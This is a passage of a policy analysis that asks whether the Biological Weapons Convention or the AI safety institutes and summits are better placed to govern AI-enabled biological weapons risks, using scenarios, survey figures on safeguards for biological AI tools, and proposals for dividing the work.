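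It is also uncertain how much AI changes the threat from individuals. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the think tank CEPA, argues that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He thinks AI allows more sophisticated designs but does not remove these obstacles. His claim that the weapons are easy to create is too simple, since most novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not complete the central tasks of making a virus, with or without an AI model. Lewis also counts only two past uses of biological weapons, which leaves out Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. His point about the difficulty of use still matters, because testing whether a novice can make a pathogen does not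 measure whether that person could spread it.

### Agreement among few or many

Ten governments should find it easier to agree than about 190, especially when each of the 190 has a veto. The Working Group's record supports this and shows why the larger group struggles to agree. Very little of what held up the August session concerned AI. Delegates disagreed about sanctions and export controls, who may give money to a fund for cooperation, and whether the rules for choosing experts should mention gender balance. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, they argued over whether an advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on the cooperation it promotes.

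These disputes affect AI because the states parties are negotiating the science mechanism as part of a package. The draft would also create a second mechanism to help countries share equipment, training and technology for peaceful biology. Many importing countries have long complained that exporters deny them such goods, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. In August delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other. Guthrie of CBW Events took this as a sign of how closely the mechanisms are linked politically. A government that cares only about AI advice must therefore also settle a decades-old argument about trade.

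Several countries contributed to the delay. Iran and Russia raised objections in several sessions, and the United States held out alone on some points, including wording on where the experts should come from. The vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft. If the rules had allowed a vote, the delegations might have finished long ago, but a state that lost the vote would have had less reason to comply.

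Lewis gives the clearest argument for a small group. He wants the parties to an agreement on AI and biological weapons to see the same danger, agree that it needs action, and be few in number. He thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to begin because its membership is so diffuse, and that each additional participant makes a deal harder to reach. He sees little interest in a formal agreement at present, and describes calls for one as "disconnected from reality".

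Lewis's other conditions count against the AI summits, though this may sound like support for them. He opposes Davos-style meetings, where business leaders take part as equals of governments, because he expects them to turn negotiations into seminars. At Seoul, companies made promises alongside governments. He also thinks any AI agreement without China has limited value. So far, the summits have produced either a specific text without China, at Seoul, or vague texts with it, at Bletchley and New Delhi.

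Lewis's own model is closer to Cold War arms control, with the leaders of the major nuclear powers at the centre. Even then he expects difficulties, since China might enter talks to slow American progress. He asks what is needed to "supplement existing agreements", with the BWC as his example, and does not propose discarding it. His argument supports talks among a few governments, which neither the summits nor the treaty's large meetings provide.

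### A company's new model

Suppose a California company finishes a model in March 2028, and its own trial shows that the model helps beginners do laboratory work they could not do otherwise. Suppose also that the BWC's science advisory mechanism exists by then.

The company learns of the problem first. If it has given the British and American institutes early access, their testers may find the same thing before release. The British institute would tell the company, British officials and allied governments. The company could act that day by holding the model back, or by adding safeguards and asking the institutes to attack them. If it chose to release the model anyway, neither institute could forbid it. The European Commission could restrict the model within the EU, but American customers would still have it. This system can deal with the danger before the public can use the model, but in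 the worst case the institutes learn of it only when the public does.

News would reach the BWC much later. The treaty does not require the company to notify anyone, so the support unit would have to learn of the trial from a government or the press. A state party could raise the matter at the annual meeting in December 2028, nine months after the trial. If that meeting gave the question to the science mechanism, the Review Group would discuss it in early 2029, the Reporting Committee would follow, and the states parties would have advice in December 2029, 21 months after the trial. The company would probably have replaced the model by then. A temporary working group might report sooner, but it would need money, and under the 2025 draft a single state party could stop it by objecting in writing. The Review Conference, which can decide for the treaty as a whole, would not meet until 2032.

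A company that builds a general-purpose AI model for peaceful use has not made a biological weapon, and its government has not broken the Biological Weapons Convention by letting it build the model. A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI of the convention would therefore not help.

Article IV would apply throughout, and the American government would not have to wait for a meeting in Geneva to act on it. But a treaty duty does not by itself give officials the power to stop a release. They would need a domestic law for that, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. If somebody then used the model to start making a weapon, the police could act at once under ordinary criminal law.

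The result changes if the company is Chinese and publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. The British and American institutes would probably examine the model only after its release, when nobody could recall the copies, and their network has no Chinese partner. But China is a party to the BWC, and Article IV binds it as it binds the United States. Other governments could ask China under the treaty what it had done to prevent misuse, although China might answer that Article IV does not mention AI models.

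## What would be lost if the AI bodies replaced the treaty, and can the two be combined?

No summit could abolish the Biological Weapons Convention. Under Article XIII the treaty lasts indefinitely, and each state party decides for itself whether to leave, which requires three months' notice and a statement of its reasons. If the AI bodies ever replaced the treaty, it would probably be because governments neglected it. They would take their questions about AI to the summits and institutes, send fewer experts to Geneva, and let the plans for a science advisory mechanism lapse.

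### A legal ban and voluntary promises

A government that wanted to be free of the BWC would have to withdraw from it publicly, but it can drop a summit promise without breaking any law, as the Seoul signatories seem to have done with risk thresholds. National AI policy can also change quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The British and American institutes also exist by executive decision, so a new government could close them.

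The treaty also supports a norm against the weapons themselves. No government says openly that it has biological weapons or wants them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons and most of them say so. This may be partly because biological weapons are hard to use.

The Soviet Union is the main evidence that a legal ban is not enough. It helped to negotiate the BWC, joined it, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. But replacing the treaty with voluntary summit texts would not fix the BWC's lack of inspectors, because those texts don't provide any either. Without a ban, the Soviet government would also have had less reason to hide its programme.

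The BWC also covers weapons that people make without AI. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, UNIDIR, 2026) includes attacks on agriculture and materiel among current biological threats, along with AI-enabled risks. An institute that tests AI models can do little against someone who uses older methods.

### A state programme that uses AI

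No AI safety institute inspects a government's weapons laboratories, yet states may be able to do more with AI than anyone else. A state programme already has experts, so AI improves its abilities less, in relative terms, than a beginner's. But even a modest improvement could matter more when a state combines it with specialist staff, secret data and automated laboratories, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

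Suppose the defence ministry of a BWC state party downloads an open-weight biological model, trains it further on secret data and uses it to design a weapon. The institutes would not learn of this from their normal work, because the ministry would not need a company's permission or leave records with one. The institutes could download the same model, train it on similar data and tell their governments what the ministry could probably do with it, but they could not find out what the ministry had done.

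The BWC has no inspectors either, so an intelligence service or a defector would have to reveal the programme. But the ministry would have broken Article I as soon as it began developing the weapon, so another state party could call for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its proposal for an investigation. A permanent member could veto any investigation into its own conduct. The treaty therefore gives accusers a legal standard and a place to make their case, but no reliable way to settle the dispute.

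The treaty's yearly declarations might help a little. The ministry would leave out its secret programme, but analysts could compare its government's declarations with satellite images and scientific publications. However, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), reports that 136 of the 189 states parties have submitted at least one declaration since 2020, but only 60 did so every year. By mid-2025, 35 had never submitted one.

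If the BWC no longer existed, the ministry could probably build and store the weapon without breaking any disarmament treaty. The Geneva Protocol would apply only once somebody used the weapon.

### Who is a member

Nearly every country belongs to the BWC, but neither China nor Russia belongs to the institutes' ten-member network. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are also moving apart on how to govern the technology (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, July 2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If this continues, China and the United States could each lead a separate group of countries with its own tests and standards.

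The American and Chinese governments still talk to each other about AI. Fudan University's May commentary, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), argued that Trump's visit to Beijing had made these discussions more pragmatic. The risks of advanced models were also due to be near the top of the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. A deal between the two governments could do more about the most capable models than BWC meetings could, but it would not bind other countries.

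The BWC also has fewer active participants than members. At the August 2026 session, a number of delegations had just one person available most of the time, and some smaller ones told Richard Guthrie of CBW Events that they could not follow all the parallel talks. The treaty still binds those countries, and other members can ask what laws they have passed.

Poorer countries would also lose Article X of the BWC, which obliges states parties to cooperate on peaceful biology and make it widely accessible. Each state decides for itself what this requires, as Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out, but the institutes' network has no such duty at all. A country that hopes to gain vaccines, equipment or training from the BWC therefore has little reason to exchange it for a group of AI testers.

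### The tools that few people test

The institutes mostly test general-purpose models from a few large companies, but there are many more biological AI tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024, including the leading chatbots. Universities made the vast majority of those whose origin is known, and most came from the United States or China.

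Only 3.2% of the models, or about 38, have any documented safeguard against misuse, and more than half of these are leading general-purpose models. Of all such general-purpose models, 95% have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier Epoch AI survey of more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov also found safeguards in fewer than 3%. The two samples differ, but they show no sign that safeguards became common as the field grew.

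Many of these tools do harmless work and need no safeguards, so the figures don't measure danger. A better guide is an index that RAND made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they examined 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 13 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for needing a closer look. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

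According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools classed in the index as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which would be eight of the 13. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain, so developers were not generally restricting access to the riskier tools.

Even a documented safeguard may not last. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

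Rules written for chatbots can also miss biological AI tools. Some governments have considered or passed reporting requirements that apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that computing power may be a poor guide to a biological tool's risk. According to Epoch AI, the largest biology training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power used to train the leading general-purpose models.

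The institutes have started to close this gap, as the British institute's two October studies show. Their work on chatbots is also becoming more relevant to biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents and biological tools may together create risks that neither creates to the same degree alone. If a beginner needs an agent to operate a tool, testing the agent covers part of the danger, but a trained biologist can use the tool without one. The BWC does not test tools at all, so the gap is a reason for the institutes to test more of them rather than leave the job to the treaty.

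### A tool released by a university

Suppose university researchers in a country with no AI safety institute want to improve vaccines, so they build a tool that predicts how mutations affect a virus. They publish the code, the training data and the model's parameters, as many academics do.

The institutes would probably hear of the tool only after publication. They could then download it without anyone's consent, test it and warn the university. Even if the university withdrew it, copies would remain, and other researchers might already have built new models from it. Epoch AI found that about one in five models in its database was built from an existing one.

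In this case, only the government of the university's country has the authority to mandate risk assessments before researchers release such tools, but Article IV of the BWC does not explicitly require it to do so. Publishing the tool breaks no BWC rule, and the government could even present the release as the scientific exchange that Article X encourages. Other states parties could offer to help write a law but could not insist that the government pass one.

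The websites that host the tool might be easier to regulate. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests that the United States could bar distributors such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that haven't passed American safety tests. The proposal deals with AI models in general. If it also covered biological tools, it could stop the university from using two of the most convenient sites, but the university could still put the files on its own server. Someone would also have to write reliable tests for hundreds of specialised tools.

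RAND plans a cheaper form of help, an observatory that would track new tools and offer a calculator developers could use to assess their own risks and find suitable safeguards. The university could use the calculator before publishing, but nobody could require it to.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Several proposals would connect the BWC with the people who test AI. At a UNIDIR panel, the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson called on the states parties to make AI and the life sciences the first topic for the proposed science advisory mechanism, according to UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*. Nelson argued that governments did not have time to spend another year choosing a topic after creating the mechanism. The proposal would cost almost nothing, but the states parties must first agree to create the mechanism.

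Nelson also wanted the BWC to encourage codes of conduct for AI engineers, who often have no training in biosecurity. The existing model is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code written mainly for laboratory scientists. Even a voluntary code is politically difficult. CBW Events reported that the American delegation proposed in August 2026 to delete the Working Group's reference to the guidelines, while China wanted to keep it.

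Another panellist, Geoffrey Otim, proposed a BWC-aligned safety framework for AI design tools. It would set common expectations for filters, audits and who may use which models, and would help countries in the Global South get protected versions. This would deal with the university's tool more directly than Nelson's plan, but it would require governments to agree on what counts as dangerous, which they did not manage for general-purpose models after Seoul.

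The most detailed division of labour comes from INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR is a non-governmental organisation that runs talks between American, Chinese and other experts. Its 20 recommendations give most of the practical work to national governments:

- Governments should require safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks, and consider what should happen when a model fails. They should also be able to test models themselves, including biological ones.
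- They should consider when to limit open access to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.
- They should set rules for companies that make DNA to order, so that these companies check both the customer and the sequence. This could stop a dangerous design from becoming a physical organism, whichever AI tool produced it.
- Each government should name an official technical contact for other governments on AI and biology.
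- At the international level, governments should strengthen the BWC and consider a way to give its members scientific support on AI.

The endorsers include Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and St Petersburg State University. Their agreement is notable when their governments agree on so little, but none of them can commit a government. Much of what they endorsed is also only a request that governments "consider" or "explore" a measure. Naming official contacts may be the easiest part to adopt, because a government could choose its AI safety institute, or a health agency if it has no institute, without waiting for a treaty meeting.

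Another model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has inspectors, a laboratory and a permanent Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts. The institutes' network could set up a similar board for biology, which would help members that have few biologists of their own. But the OPCW has nearly universal membership and a legal right to inspect chemical plants, while the network has ten members, none of which could use the board's findings to inspect another country. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* (2026) instead proposes bringing technical experts into diplomatic and security work. For the BWC, this could mean that governments include their institute's testers in their delegations to Geneva.

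### The American plan for AI verification

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the speech a meaningful shift in rhetoric and noted that Russia quickly described the proposal as "brilliant". NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed the proposal.

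Little followed. The United States submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings that December, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the blog The Trench by a long-time participant in the treaty's meetings. Instead, it held a lunchtime event where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to improve the yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI. In August 2026, the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the Working Group's text on verification.

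The technical obstacles are also serious. Smith and colleagues point out that scientific papers, genetic databases and social media give an incomplete picture, and that peaceful and forbidden research often look the same. The BWC also has no body that could check a suspected violation flagged by an AI system or hear the accused state's reply. Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that the idea had not gone beyond exploratory talks.

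AI could do more modest work for the treaty, such as helping officials fill in their declarations and find inconsistencies with earlier ones. Smith and colleagues attribute most missing reports to a lack of staff and continuity, not to political resistance, so this help would be useful. Nelson suggested a practice exercise in which states parties use AI to search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated violation. This would show how many of those signs the system finds and how many false alarms it raises before anyone uses it to accuse a government.

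### Other venues

Some of this work could go to bodies outside both systems. Guthrie of CBW Events points out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators there would not have to balance the details of two mechanisms, one for science advice and one for cooperation. He also sees room under the protocol for science advice on investigating alleged attacks. But the protocol bans only use, so it would apply too late in both the ministry's case and the university's. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, which met in Geneva in the summer of 2026. They include far more countries than the institutes' network, but their mandate excludes military matters. In November 2026 the British prime minister's office announced that Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human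 control of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so it could bring the main AI powers into an agreement on testing. But it has no inspectors and cannot make binding law, and Britain would have to persuade the other members to include biological risks.
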